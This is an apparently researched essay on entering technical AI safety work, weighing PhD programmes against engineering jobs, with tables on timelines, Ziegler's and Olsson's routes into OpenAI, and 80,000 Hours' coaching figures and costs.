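Wiblin asked Leike about readers who held back because they were not among the best mathematicians in the country. Leike thought they were mistaken. In his view, theoretical work required being really good at mathematics, but for experiments it was enough to understand the basics, such as linear algebra and statistics, and to be comfortable with uncertainty.

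### What the degree costs

A PhD took four to six years and paid relatively little, and Batty warned that people who dropped out would lose most of its value. He described doctoral study as notoriously hard on mental health, often because students feel isolated or struggle to organise their own work.

He also expected more competition. About 700 students had signed up for one introductory machine learning course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and many departments had received record numbers of doctoral applications that year. Leike added that few professors remained to train students because so many senior researchers had left universities. Wiblin said in the same interview that the charity was often reluctant to suggest PhDs to people who weren't really sure they wanted to work in the area.

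Batty's warning about dropping out was probably too strong. Amodei told 80,000 Hours that a number of people did a year or two of a PhD, interned at a lab such as OpenAI or DeepMind, and then got hired. In the United States, a student could usually leave with a master's degree after about two years. In 2018, 80,000 Hours told its listeners that Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler had both left PhDs and become engineers at OpenAI. Neither Batty nor Leike gave the numbers an undecided reader most needed, which were estimates of what proportion of applicants got a place, finished the degree or found a safety job afterwards.

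### How soon would it pay off?

A reader convinced by Batty's review in June 2017 would normally have applied to American programmes that winter and started in autumn 2018, more than a year later. The next table combines Batty's figures for the length of a PhD with Leike's advice to leave safety until the last one or two years.

| Path | PhD begins | Turns to safety | Finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
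| British PhD of four years | 2017 | 2019–2020 | 2021 |
| American PhD of five or six years | 2017 | 2020–2022 | 2022–2023 |
| American PhD, after reading the 2017 review | 2018 | 2021–2023 | 2023–2024 |
| Two-year master's from 2017, then a British PhD | 2019 | 2021–2022 | 2023 |

The five years a PhD took seemed a short delay at the time. Wiblin thought human-level AI was unlikely within 20 years, so a student who finished in 2023 could expect many years of work before it arrived. As people came to expect it sooner, those five years took up a larger share of the time left.

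Suppose Maya, the mathematics graduate with two offers, could also start an engineering job on a safety team now. If she does a five-year PhD instead, she will have fewer years of safety work before advanced AI arrives, so each of those years has to be worth more for the PhD to be the better choice. The table shows how much more, first if none of her PhD work helps with safety, and then if her last two years as a student count fully as safety work.

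| Advanced AI arrives in | Years of work without the PhD | Years of work after it | Each year must be worth | If the last two PhD years count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 7 | 2 | 3.5 times as much | 1.75 times |
| 10 years | 10 | 5 | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 15 years | 15 | 10 | 1.5 times | 1.25 times |
| 30 years | 30 | 25 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |

With 30 years to go, almost any real improvement in her research justifies the degree. With seven, it has to transform her, or she has to start on safety while she is still a student. (The table flatters the job a little, since Maya would spend part of her first year or two there learning as well. It also assumes that she has the job, which most applicants don't.)

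In *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), Charlie Rogers-Smith thought PhDs looked bad if AGI was five years away, because students would probably do nothing useful in time, but that the delay mattered less if AGI was 15 years away. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety research organisation FAR.AI after a PhD at Berkeley, made a similar argument with Ortega and McGowan in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*. They wrote that learning to lead research takes about five years, which makes little sense if AGI is five years away but leaves another five years to contribute if it is ten years away.

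Alex Lawsen, an adviser at 80,000 Hours, argued that people deciding whether to do a PhD gave too much weight to forecast dates for AGI. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (Lawsen, 2023) used estimates from the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters there gave a 9% chance that AGI, by the site's definition, had already arrived, and a 41% chance that it would arrive after January 2029, six years later. Excluding the 9%, a student starting a six-year PhD had a 45% chance (41/91) of finishing before AGI. Even if the student did nothing useful during the PhD, and all work after AGI was worthless, the degree would be worth doing if it made their later work slightly more than twice as valuable. Lawsen thought personal fit could easily make that much difference, and that the forecasts deserved less trust than their precision suggested.

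The 45% figure counts every career that begins before AGI as equally valuable. Somebody who graduates a year before AGI has much less time to work than somebody who started six years earlier, and Maya's table accounts for this. On the other hand, safety researchers may do their most useful work shortly before AGI, when they can see what the systems look like. One commenter agreed that fit matters but argued that shorter timelines should raise the standard of fit for starting a PhD, so fewer people should do one. That seems right, and it is compatible with Lawsen's advice to most individuals, who know far more about their own suitability than about when AGI will arrive.

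### Does a PhD teach the right things?

People in the field disagreed about the training as well as the delay. Rogers-Smith described "pretty widespread disagreement" about PhDs and thought most of it was about how well they teach research taste, the ability to judge whether a question is worth pursuing.

Gleave and colleagues make the most detailed argument that a PhD teaches people to choose good research ideas. Testing an idea can take six months, so a researcher working alone may find out only twice a year whether an idea was any good. A good adviser can often tell much sooner whether an idea is promising, and a student can propose a new one every week and hear the adviser's reasons. Students also get several years of funding and, with a relaxed adviser, the freedom to try two or more risky projects. Engineers in companies learn to build things faster, but Gleave thinks they usually work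 on other people's ideas and get little practice at choosing their own.

The backgrounds of people who do the job give some support for this. Rogers-Smith found that most people who lead research projects have PhDs, even at organisations that don't ask for one, and DeepMind explicitly required the degree for its research scientists. But Rogers-Smith could also name ten people without PhDs who were doing that work and clearly deserved funding. It's also unclear how much the training contributes, because universities admit people who have already shown they can do research. Gleave concedes that selection may explain much of PhD students' success.

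Gleave also concedes that a PhD teaches students very little about judging whether a result would matter for safety. This is a problem for Leike's original plan, because a student who spends three or four years learning to choose projects by the standards of machine learning conferences may start safety research with excellent technical skills but poor judgement about what to use them on. Gleave recommends safety workshops, internships and reading groups to make up for this.

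Someone who quit a PhD in Germany makes a harsher case in *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*. They argue that academics often ask first whether an idea would make a popular paper, that most papers change nothing outside the university, and that people inside AI companies learn much sooner which safety problems are urgent. University researchers also lack the computing power to train large models and full access to the most advanced ones. When a reader asked about this, the former student called it a medium-sized problem, since academics can still create tests for dangerous behaviour or study how smaller models work.

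The same post contains a less obvious argument for the PhD. If Maya takes a job at a safety organisation, she probably displaces another applicant who also cares about safety. If she takes a university place, she may displace somebody who would have studied something else, so the field gains an extra researcher. 80,000 Hours once applied this replaceability reasoning to bankers. The argument was probably stronger in 2017 than it is now, because safety has since become fashionable in computer science departments, and the person Maya displaces today may well have planned to work on it too. Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher, told Transformer in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that safety was a very hot topic and that academia had no shortage of students.

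One commenter on Gleave's post argued that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing, and sometimes encourage fraud. The commenter thought that almost any other job would be better preparation for research than a PhD without an honest and capable adviser. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such labs but rejected the conclusion. In Gleave and colleagues' discussion thread, he pointed to habits that people learn even in a mediocre programme, such as comparing a new method with a baseline, repeating an experiment with different random seeds and reporting confidence intervals. He often found these missing from the work of safety researchers who had neither done a PhD nor been closely supervised by an experienced researcher. This is only his impression, but readers can check published work for these habits.

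### The advice now

80,000 Hours no longer treats a PhD as the normal way into AI safety research, and it calls Batty's review outdated. Its current career review, *AI safety technical research*, distinguishes research leads, who propose projects and set their direction, from contributors, who carry them out. A PhD is "practically the default" for leads, although contributors sometimes become leads without one. Strong software engineers can apply for some jobs straight away.

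It has also changed its advice on when to start on safety. Leike told students to wait until the end of the degree, but the current review recommends, other things being equal, a PhD in which the student can do useful safety work. That is easier to arrange than in 2016, when few departments had anybody working on the subject. Gleave still accepts a shorter delay, and thinks it is fine to spend the first year or two on other people's projects, including ones unrelated to safety.

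Getting into a machine learning PhD programme has become harder. For a top-20 programme, an applicant now probably needs something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference. Many people will have to spend a year or two as a research assistant to reach that level, which makes a six-year commitment closer to eight.

80,000 Hours follows Lawsen on timing. It argues that fit matters more than when AI arrives, that students can do useful work during the degree, and that they can drop out if AI arrives sooner than they expected. In its review, it describes the arrival of transformative AI by the end of the 2030s as plausible, but it justified its change of strategy in 2025 by saying AGI might come by 2030. The argument about fit holds for either date, but the claim that delay does little harm is much less convincing if AGI comes by 2030.

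Other recent guides concentrate on keeping the choice open. In *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* (November 2024), Bilal Chughtai told junior safety researchers without firm plans to apply, because applying takes relatively little effort and they can still leave a PhD for something better. The former student in Germany decided before starting that they would reconsider later, and credits this with making it possible to quit. They think many others stay too long because leaving feels like failure. Lewis Hammond's *How to do a PhD in AI safety* is for people who have already chosen the degree, and it warns them against crowded research areas and against letting ordinary academic incentives direct their work.

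Benjamin Todd still thinks most people have time to prepare on all but the most extreme short timelines, as he argued in May 2026 in *Your Biggest Lever* on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. The same month he told 80,000 Hours, in *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, that not everyone needs to bet on the shortest of his three scenarios, which range from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. A new graduate can do far less today than a senior official, and so loses less by spending time on training.

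An American PhD takes five or six years, so a student who begins one in autumn 2027 will finish in 2032 or 2033. In Todd's shortest scenario, AGI will have arrived before that student reaches the last two years of the degree, which is when Leike advised readers in 2016 to start working on safety.

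## When could someone skip the PhD and become a safety engineer?

A strong programmer who wanted to work on AI safety in 2018 could sometimes start within months. A few jobs on safety teams required no machine learning, and others were open to people who had taught themselves enough to implement published algorithms. In November 2018, 80,000 Hours described this route in detail for readers who might otherwise have spent six years on a PhD.

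### Why safety teams wanted programmers

By 2017 some safety researchers were running experiments on working systems, which required writing code. That July the programmer Jeff Kaufman, who was looking into the case for worrying about AI, summarised Amodei's outlook in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017). Amodei thought people could do the most valuable safety research in the same way as any other machine learning research, and that it would also help solve present-day problems.

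Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had just done an experiment of this kind. They wanted a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, but a formula that scores backflips is hard to write. So they showed people pairs of clips of the robot and asked which attempt was better. After a few hundred comparisons, the system had learned what people were looking for and could use that as its reward. Somebody had to write the software that showed the clips, recorded the answers and trained the robot.

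Daniel Ziegler joined OpenAI's safety team in May 2018 as its first research engineer. He and Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain, described their work in *PhD or programming?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2018). Ziegler estimated that about 75% of a machine learning researcher's work is the same as an engineer's. He took on some of that work, which gave two of the team's researchers, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, more time to think about what to build. The team had since grown to about six people and also wanted an ordinary software engineer, for jobs such as building a website to collect human feedback.

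Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that only some safety problems were ready for engineers. She worked on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel them. Researchers in that area broadly agreed on the questions and how to approach them, so a competent newcomer could help. An extra programmer would make little difference on questions that nobody yet knew how to approach.

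Amodei had hinted at the engineering route in his July 2017 interview with 80,000 Hours. He encouraged PhD students to apply, but said OpenAI did not care much whether applicants had a PhD. He said a 17-year-old with no formal education could start at home with a graphics processor costing about $1,000, and he had considered buying processors for teenagers who could not afford one. He expected more than half of the job to be implementing models, and said that doing so was a good proxy for the test OpenAI gave applicants.

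OpenAI's safety team then consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due to start in a few weeks. Amodei had given listeners a good way to test themselves, but those who passed had hardly any jobs to apply for.

### The 2018 guide

Olsson turned the advice into written steps in 80,000 Hours' *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018). She asked readers for a technical degree or comparable experience, an interest in AI safety and, usually, a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. They also needed to be good enough to pass a software engineering interview at Google.

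The Google benchmark rules out most of the people who might have wanted to skip a PhD. Olsson's quick route into machine learning was for people who had already spent years learning to program. Maya, the mathematics graduate from the earlier examples, might well have needed a year or two in an ordinary software job first.

Readers who met the benchmark could apply for some jobs immediately. Olsson gave these examples of openings:

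| Employer | Job | Machine learning experience |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI safety team | Software engineer, including interfaces for human feedback | Not required |
| MIRI | Software engineer | Not required |
| Ought | Research engineer, ideally keen on functional programming or compilers | Not required |
| OpenAI safety team | Machine learning engineer | Expected |
| DeepMind | Research engineer, on either of two safety-related teams | Expected |
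| Google AI | Research software engineer | Expected |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | Visiting research engineer for one or two years | Expected |

(Ought was a small organisation testing whether people could answer hard questions by splitting them into pieces and giving each piece to somebody who thought about it only briefly. The safety team at OpenAI hoped to train AI systems in a similar way.)

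For the other jobs, Olsson suggested first finding out whether the work was bearable, and recommended a blog post by Matthew Rahtz on what he learned from reproducing a reinforcement learning paper. The next step was to learn the basics through a free online course from fast.ai or Google. Someone with a full-time job could study for a few hours a week, or ask their manager for a day a week to learn machine learning and try it on one of the company's projects.

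After the basics, the reader would choose a branch of machine learning that mattered to a particular lab, read a few dozen of its key papers and reimplement a handful of the main algorithms. Olsson expected this to take at least 200 hours of focused work, which is five weeks full-time or 20 weeks at ten hours a week. The reader did not need to invent anything, keep up with the latest papers or work on safety yet. Olsson thought well-known algorithms were probably better for learning.

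She also told readers to email the team they hoped to join as soon as they reached this stage, and to include a specific plan of study. On the podcast she said that people often set themselves a huge reading list, and that someone already in the job could tell them to drop half or two-thirds of it. She preferred goals a person could check, such as making a particular algorithm play Atari games, because someone who sets out to "learn reinforcement learning" never knows whether they have finished.

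Readers who could not get a safety job could take a related one and move into safety later. The same month, a post called *Current AI safety roles for software engineers* surveyed the main organisations' engineering needs, and Olsson joined the discussion on the forum LessWrong. She had met several fairly junior researchers at the big labs who cared about the long-term risks and worked on relevant problems without belonging to a safety team. This suggested to her that anyone hired by Google Brain or DeepMind could probably find a suitable mentor and project.

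This made the route look much wider, but Olsson had also told Wiblin and Harris that simply joining an organisation and caring about the issue was not a plan for having an impact. A person in such a job needed some idea of which skill or position they were working towards, and had to consider whether their work in the meantime might do harm by making AI more powerful.

### Ziegler's six weeks

Ziegler had studied computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and started a machine learning PhD at Stanford, but he went on leave after two weeks. He had a lot of machine learning to catch up on. He had no research idea of his own that he thought would make much difference to safety, but as an engineer he could work on other people's ideas.

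In January 2018 Ziegler asked Amodei how to prepare for a job on the team. Amodei sent him a colleague's list of about 50 important papers on deep reinforcement learning and told him to read them and implement some. Ziegler and a housemate got through 20 to 30, spending about an hour and a half reading each paper and half an hour discussing it, or 40 to 60 hours in total. Most of the six weeks went to writing and debugging code.

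They implemented two families of algorithms. In Q-learning, a program estimates how much total reward each available action will eventually bring, and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It then corrects the estimate using what happened next:

new target = reward just received + discount × best estimate from the new situation

Suppose the program estimates that moving left in a game is worth 10 points. It moves left, scores 1 point, and now estimates that its best next move is worth 12. With a discount of 0.99, which makes later points count slightly less, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 12 = 12.88. Training moves the old estimate of 10 slightly towards 12.88. After millions of these corrections, the estimates can become good enough for the program to play well.

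DQN, the version DeepMind used on Atari games, makes the estimates with a neural network and retrains it on stored records of earlier play. Ziegler and his housemate added two refinements, prioritised replay and double DQN. Prioritised replay trains more often on the records where the estimate was furthest off. Double DQN uses one network to choose the action and another to estimate its value, because a program that always picks the highest of several uncertain estimates tends to pick one that is too high by chance.

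The second family, policy gradients, adjusts the program's behaviour more directly. The network gives a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. A2C uses a second estimate to predict how well the program should do, and compares the actual results with that prediction. PPO also limits how far each update changes the program's behaviour, because one big change based on a lucky game can ruin a program that was playing well. DDPG is for actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to turn a robot's joint.

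The pair spent two to ten days on each algorithm. They tested it first on an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and then on harder ones, such as the Atari game Breakout. For some algorithms, they stopped once the program more or less worked. With PPO, they kept going until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI Baselines, OpenAI's published reference implementations.

Getting that close was much harder than getting PPO to run. The housemates lost a week to one bug. Their program was supposed to receive a bonus for varying its actions, but it kept settling on the same few. When they turned the bonus up as far as it would go, nothing changed, so they knew the bonus itself was broken. A function in TensorFlow, Google's machine learning software, did not pass the training signal through one of its inputs. Google had already replaced the function in the next version.

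Even this mattered less than some details of how Baselines prepared the game's images, such as turning them grey and combining several frames. Copying these details improved their results more than fixing bugs did. Olsson had also found, when learning other algorithms, that papers often leave out the tricks that make a method work, so she preferred to go through published code line by line and ask why the programmers had made each choice.

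Ziegler got the job, and MIRI also offered him one. He told Wiblin and Harris that his knowledge was still "pretty shaky" when the six weeks ended and that he had got through his interviews despite being weak on some of the basics. He wished he had spent a little more time on the concepts and the mathematics.

### Was it really six weeks instead of six years?

Wiblin and Harris compared Ziegler's six weeks of preparation with a PhD that might have taken six years. The comparison is fair in one respect, because Ziegler wanted to help with safety research and started years earlier than he might have. But he began the six weeks with a computer science degree and years of programming experience, and he kept learning after OpenAI hired him.

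Ziegler also had not learned everything a PhD is supposed to teach. In *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, Gleave separates four skills: software engineering, turning research ideas into working models, choosing research directions, and theory. He thinks good software engineers can typically learn to build the models, although it takes time to get used to. The last two skills usually take much longer to learn, whether in a PhD programme or an industrial lab. Ziegler hoped to move towards proposing his own research, and both he and Olsson thought a PhD could make sense for someone who already had questions they wanted to pursue.

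For someone who wanted the engineering job, though, the attempt was so cheap that it did not need a high chance of success. Suppose a programmer is about to start a six-year PhD purely to qualify for one. Six weeks is about 2% of that time, so preparing and applying first saves time on average if the chance of an offer is better than about 1 in 50. If the preparation takes three months, and half the PhD would have been useful safety work anyway, the chance needs to be about 1 in 12. (This ignores living costs, which are a serious obstacle for someone who has to leave a job to study.)

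So a programmer could reasonably follow Ziegler's example without expecting the same result. It would have been a mistake to quit a good job assuming that an offer would follow six weeks later.

### How typical was Ziegler?

When Wiblin asked whether others could move as quickly, Ziegler said that few people had tried and that he would expect it to take somewhat longer by default. He had a housemate working beside him, for up to 12 hours a day in some weeks, and enough money to spend a couple of months on it. He also had a study list from the man whose team he wanted to join. Stanford had already admitted him to its PhD programme with no real background in machine learning, based on research in which he helped prove that a computer's file system would never lose data.

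Olsson attributed much of her career to luck. She had left a neuroscience PhD at New York University after three years, and asked OpenAI for work in spring 2016, just as it was hiring software engineers. A year earlier or later, it might not have hired her. Her first job there was building game environments for other people's AI systems. In 2018 she told Wiblin and Harris that she didn't think her technical work had had much impact yet.

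She was still more optimistic than Ziegler about other people. Asked what fraction of software developers could make a similar move, she said "most", and thought the main barrier was finding time to retrain. That was a guess by someone who had succeeded and mostly met other people in the field. Passing Google's interview was also a much higher bar than working as a developer, so her estimate is hard to reconcile with her own guide.

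Rahtz, a third example, also became an engineer at DeepMind, and Gleave considers Rahtz's account of learning machine learning representative. But Rahtz, Olsson and Ziegler all got in. To judge how risky the route was, a reader would need to know how many people spent 200 hours on it without getting in.

There is little evidence about people for whom this route did not work. Ziegler knew of a couple of good software engineers who did trials with OpenAI's safety team and found machine learning too frustrating to continue. One of them went to work at MIRI. The people Olsson most often saw fail had read widely about machine learning without aiming at a particular job, and ended up prepared for none. Neither she nor Ziegler could say much about the most worrying outcome, in which applicants prepared well and were still turned down.

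They also gave different advice on how soon a person could tell whether the work suited them. Ziegler suggested trying to replicate a paper for a couple of days to find out quickly whether the work was painful. Olsson had seen an engineer at OpenAI spend a whole month debugging one algorithm, and thought that people would not learn much from odd weekends. Both can be right, because a few days may be enough to discover that you hate the work, but being slow at first is poor evidence that you are bad at it.

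Employers later set more specific standards. According to 80,000 Hours' current review of the career, DeepMind's safety team uses a rough test in which someone is probably worth interviewing if they share the team's interests and can reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic, an AI company that Amodei and other former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, would immediately interview anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine learning library or fix a very serious bug in one. 80,000 Hours adds that many people find independent study hard because it provides little structure or mentorship.

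The route could be confusing even for experienced programmers. In *Concerns about AI safety career change*, a software engineer and consultant in Japan described spending about 15 hours reading about the field and ending up with more questions than before. The engineer struggled to find accounts by other engineers, to tell the organisations apart, and to learn whether experience building user interfaces was useful. If a team had replied, following Olsson's advice to contact one would have helped with all of this.

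### Bigger experiments, and then AI that writes code

In February 2022, 80,000 Hours wrote in a note added to the top of Olsson's guide that the need for software engineers seemed even greater than in 2018, and that newcomers needed less knowledge of AI safety than the guide implied.

The note linked to *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*, a post Andy Jones (2021) wrote while Anthropic was recruiting. Jones explained that running safety experiments on a real AI system now took hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of custom code, and that few people in AI safety had learned to handle projects of that size. Ziegler had prepared by writing small programs that he and a housemate could understand completely, but an engineer who had spent years keeping a large company's software running now had useful experience that six weeks of reading papers could not replace.

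Gleave found that most industry groups he spoke to slightly preferred to add researchers, but would rather hire a great engineer than an average researcher. By 2024 employers especially wanted people who could do some research and some engineering. In interviews for *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (yams, Jones and colleagues, 2024), safety teams at the large labs prioritised "iterators", researchers who can quickly run experiments within an existing line of work. Small safety organisations also put iterators first, ahead of machine learning engineers.

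AI has since taken over some of the coding that engineers used to do. In late 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, published by MATS Research, which trains newcomers to AI safety research. Some teams at the leading AI companies told him that the way they worked had completely changed within three years, and teams were starting to have AI agents build whole features on their own.

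Senior engineers got much more out of these tools than junior ones. They noticed when the AI's design was bad and told it what to change, while junior engineers often accepted code that somebody later had to rewrite. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years, and more people who could judge which research was worth doing and direct AI systems to do it.

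Teichman describes his findings as a synthesis of impressions. When a reader asked how well MATS's 2024 report had held up, he said he had not formally checked. The forecast could easily be wrong about dates. The difference between senior and junior engineers is better supported, because managers were describing what they already saw.

Software engineering was still in demand in December 2025, when Rohin Shah, who leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that his team needed more of it, relative to machine learning research, than one or two years earlier. The team already had plenty of ideas for making Gemini, Google's main AI model, safer. The difficulty was adding them to a product that had to meet perhaps a hundred other requirements, such as answering quickly and speaking many languages, because a safety change could interfere with any of them. Shah wanted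 people who would do the obvious thing and get it working, though they still needed to understand machine learning well enough to test whether it had worked.

This is more encouraging for engineers at the big companies than for those outside them. Teichman found that the leading AI companies rely heavily on their existing engineers for this kind of work, because those engineers already know the company's systems and standards. The work also usually takes skills that people build over years in industry. A lab that is short of safety engineers can therefore still have little to offer someone in Ziegler's position in 2018, with a recent degree and six weeks of machine learning. Shah added that Google DeepMind was hiring less than Anthropic or OpenAI.

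Reproducing a known algorithm also proves less to an employer than it did when applicants had to write every line. The judgement Ziegler used to track down his missing bonus is still valuable, but he would now need another way to show it. *I'm an experienced SWE*, by the AI safety course provider BlueDot Impact, suggests small experiments with uncertain results. A software engineer could test whether a safety technique developed on one company's model works on another's, or replicate a paper with one variable changed, and then publish the findings. The engineer would still have to get messy research code to run, but would also have to decide what is worth testing and whether to believe the result.

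People still make the move. In *A plea to the laid off from an ex-Googler*, Jen B. mentions an Amazon engineer who joined the technical staff of Andon Labs after a programme at BlueDot, and a Google engineer who became a research fellow working alongside the safety organisation Redwood Research. She writes that most people who changed careers this way had no master plan and just sent some applications and had some conversations. Her examples are also successes, and both engineers had already worked at companies about as hard to get into as the one Olsson used as her benchmark.

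## How did readers get from an article to a place in the field?

Daniel Ziegler got his reading list by asking Dario Amodei for one. Most readers of 80,000 Hours had no contacts at an AI lab and could not find out from a career review whether they were good enough or whom to write to. In 2017 the charity's staff began picking out the most promising readers, talking to each for up to an hour and introducing them to people in the field.

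### From workshops to one-to-one calls

The charity stopped giving workshops in February 2017 and moved its in-person staff to individual coaching, because it had found an efficient way to meet strong candidates. Its AI problem profile ended with an offer of help for anyone who wanted to work on AI safety. About 3,000 people viewed the profile each month, and one or two of them were excellent people to coach.

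80,000 Hours staff judged results by counting plan changes. They recorded one when somebody reported switching to a career plan that they expected to do more good, at least partly because of 80,000 Hours. Staff rated each change by its expected impact. A 10, the highest rating at the time, often went to someone starting graduate school to work on AI safety. On this measure, 80,000 Hours found that an hour of coaching achieved more than an hour of workshops, and produced many more changes rated 10.

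Staff were now working with people they had chosen for their promise, and they credited the improvement to this narrower targeting. The improvement therefore isn't evidence that a call would help a given person more than a workshop.

The process had settled by June. Staff published articles and podcast interviews about the priority paths, and ended most of them with an invitation to apply for coaching. They ranked applicants by their chances of entering one of those paths, how much they cared about doing good, and how much the charity could help them. Successful applicants wrote out their plans and questions, then had a Skype call of 30 to 60 minutes. The coach first tried to resolve whatever was stopping the person from choosing between options, then introduced them to specialists and suggested particular jobs and sources of funding. Some people also got follow-up emails or another call.

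80,000 Hours reported that its staff spent 889 hours advising 278 people from June to December 2017, or about three hours per person. The call itself took up a small part of that time, which also included choosing applicants, preparing and following up.

Both coaches were new to the job at the start of the year, and neither specialised in AI. 80,000 Hours therefore added three paid specialist mentors in 2017 and sent people to them after coaching. It also hired Niel Bowerman to specialise in AI policy. Technical safety research, its largest focus that year, still had no staff specialist at the end of 2018, although the charity was open to hiring one.

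### One month's figures

The charity published figures for September 2017, which it considered a typical month.

| Stage | People | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Visited the website | 162,640 | |
| Read a problem profile or career review for at least five minutes | 3,042 | 2% |
| Applied for coaching | 225 | 7% |
| Ranked as top applicants | 43 | 19% |
| Received coaching | 41 | 95% |
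| Expected to make a change rated 10 within 6 months | about 4 | 10% |
| Expected to make one within 18 months | about 8 | 20% of those coached |

Most visitors left quickly, and 60% of them were new to the site. Of the 3,042 who stayed to read, some read about careers unrelated to AI or any other priority. Staff turned down about four out of five applicants, then coached nearly everyone they wanted to. They expected one in five of the people they coached to make a large change within 18 months, or about one for every 20,000 visitors.

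The percentages simplify the process. Many applicants came from conferences or through friends, so fewer than 7% of the long readers applied. People took about two years, on average, to get from first using the website to reporting a change rated 10, so most of September's visitors would have needed much longer than a month to reach the last stage in the table, if they ever did.

80,000 Hours spent $65,000 in September, or roughly $8,100 for each of the 8 changes it expected. The $65,000 was about a twelfth of the year's budget, so it paid for everything the charity did, including work meant to attract readers in later years, and in that respect $8,100 is too high.

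But the 8 was a forecast. The 10% rate of plan changes in the first six months came from recent experience, while the 20% rate for 18 months was a rough estimate. If nobody else had changed plans after six months, the cost would have been about $15,900 per change. If the rate had reached 30%, it would have been about $5,300. Staff recorded 7 changes rated 10 that September, mostly from coaching in earlier months. Using that number, the cost would be $9,300 per change.

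The figure also excludes the value of the work staff could have done elsewhere. EA organisations had told the charity that an extra year of a senior employee's work was worth $1.2 million to them, and a junior employee's $400,000. Staff assumed that a third of their own team could have taken senior jobs of this kind and another third junior ones, so they valued a year of one person's time at $528,000. Adding this raised the cost per change to $42,000. A year later, 80,000 Hours no longer considered these estimates reliable enough to report.

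The $8,100 also excludes the time of the researchers who answered questions from people the charity sent to them. It is not the cost of producing a trained safety researcher. In 2018 staff described a typical change rated 10 as a person with roughly a 10% chance, in practice a bit higher, of succeeding in a more important position. At exactly 10%, each success would cost about $81,000, not counting the value of the work anyone gave up.

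### Who got a call?

80,000 Hours recorded where 274 top applicants came from:

| Source | Top applicants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals on the website | 132 | 48% |
| EA Global, the movement's main conferences | 62 | 23% |
| Online forms for reporting a plan change | 17 | 6% |
| Referrals | 15 | 5% |
| Staff asking them personally | 8 | 3% |
| Unknown | 40 | 15% |

Even those who applied through the website had often encountered effective altruism already, since staff mainly coached people with some connection to the movement. Advertising to strangers worked less well. An $11,000 Facebook campaign aimed at students and graduates of top universities brought in about 3,500 newsletter subscribers but only 13 coaching applications, at about $850 per application.

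More than half of the people who switched their plans to technical AI safety had similar stories. They were in their early or mid-twenties, had studied a quantitative subject, and knew about effective altruism without being active in it. They found the charity's articles more concrete about what to do next than anything else they had read. In coaching, they compared safety research with their other options and got further reading, such as Jan Leike's syllabus and a bibliography from the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The coach also introduced them to someone in the field, such as a PhD student working on safety.

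Zac Kenton was further along than most readers. In 2016 he was doing a PhD in theoretical physics in London and planned to stay in academia. The career guide led him to effective altruism, and he decided to switch to AI safety. When he had his advising session, he was working as a data scientist. 80,000 Hours put him in touch with several safety researchers and helped him plan how to publish in machine learning and apply for jobs. By the end of 2018 he was a postdoctoral researcher in machine learning at Oxford, based at the Future of Humanity Institute. Some of his colleagues at the data science company had also been interested in AI safety, so he might have found another route into the field.

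In 2017 and 2018, people who made large changes credited the charity's online research more often than its one-to-one advice. Asked what had mattered most, 16 of 42 named the research and 14 the advice in 2017, and 21 of 39 named the research and 12 the advice in 2018. Advice came first among 13 people with changes rated 100, a higher category for those who had moved into promising positions in a priority path. Five of them named advice, four named a conversation with someone in the community, and two named online research. The samples are small, but it makes sense that articles can persuade someone to apply for a degree, while getting a job more often depends on meeting people.

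80,000 Hours' 2015 career review said that people entering AI safety research should be able to get into a top-20 machine learning PhD programme. Early in 2018, some leading people in the field told staff that the standard should be the world's top three or so. 80,000 Hours settled on the top ten in its updated review but remained unsure. Some people it had coached in 2017 were therefore following a standard that it no longer recommended. Staff were not certain enough of the new standard to tell them to change course, and thought a machine learning degree would leave them with good alternatives anyway.

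80,000 Hours had more applicants for coaching than it could handle. The wait had grown to over six weeks by November 2017, and applications were closed for most of 2018. The charity advised 217 people that year, and 3,800 joined a waiting list. In a forum discussion of the *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*, a reader calculated that one adviser could see about 100 people a year and asked why the charity planned to have only four.

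The waiting list made demand look larger than it was. Staff estimated that about 10% of the people on it, or 380, were top applicants. When they invited 2,098 people from the list to apply, only 23% did, and 16% of those who applied, fewer than 80 people, made the top group. Four advisers could probably have seen nearly everyone the charity most wanted to advise. Hiring more advisers would also have taken senior staff away from writing and running the existing programmes.

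### Finding people for jobs, and jobs for people

Besides helping the people it coached find suitable jobs, 80,000 Hours tried headhunting, which meant finding people for specific vacancies. In 2017 one of its coaches, Peter McIntyre, spent three weeks headhunting for top jobs. Two people were hired and seven got trials, which was better than the charity had expected.

McIntyre began headhunting full-time in September 2018, with a professional headhunter as his adviser. He ran an intensive search for a head of research operations at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, and found someone who got the job. But he could serve only a couple of organisations thoroughly. After about five months of headhunting in total, 80,000 Hours had recorded one or two plan changes from it, too few to show whether headhunting worked better than coaching, though staff suspected it might.

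80,000 Hours started its job board in 2017 as a list of about ten especially promising vacancies. The board received over 70,000 views and brought in several coaching applications a week, but 80,000 Hours knew of no clear case of anyone changing jobs because of it and did not plan to put more work into it.

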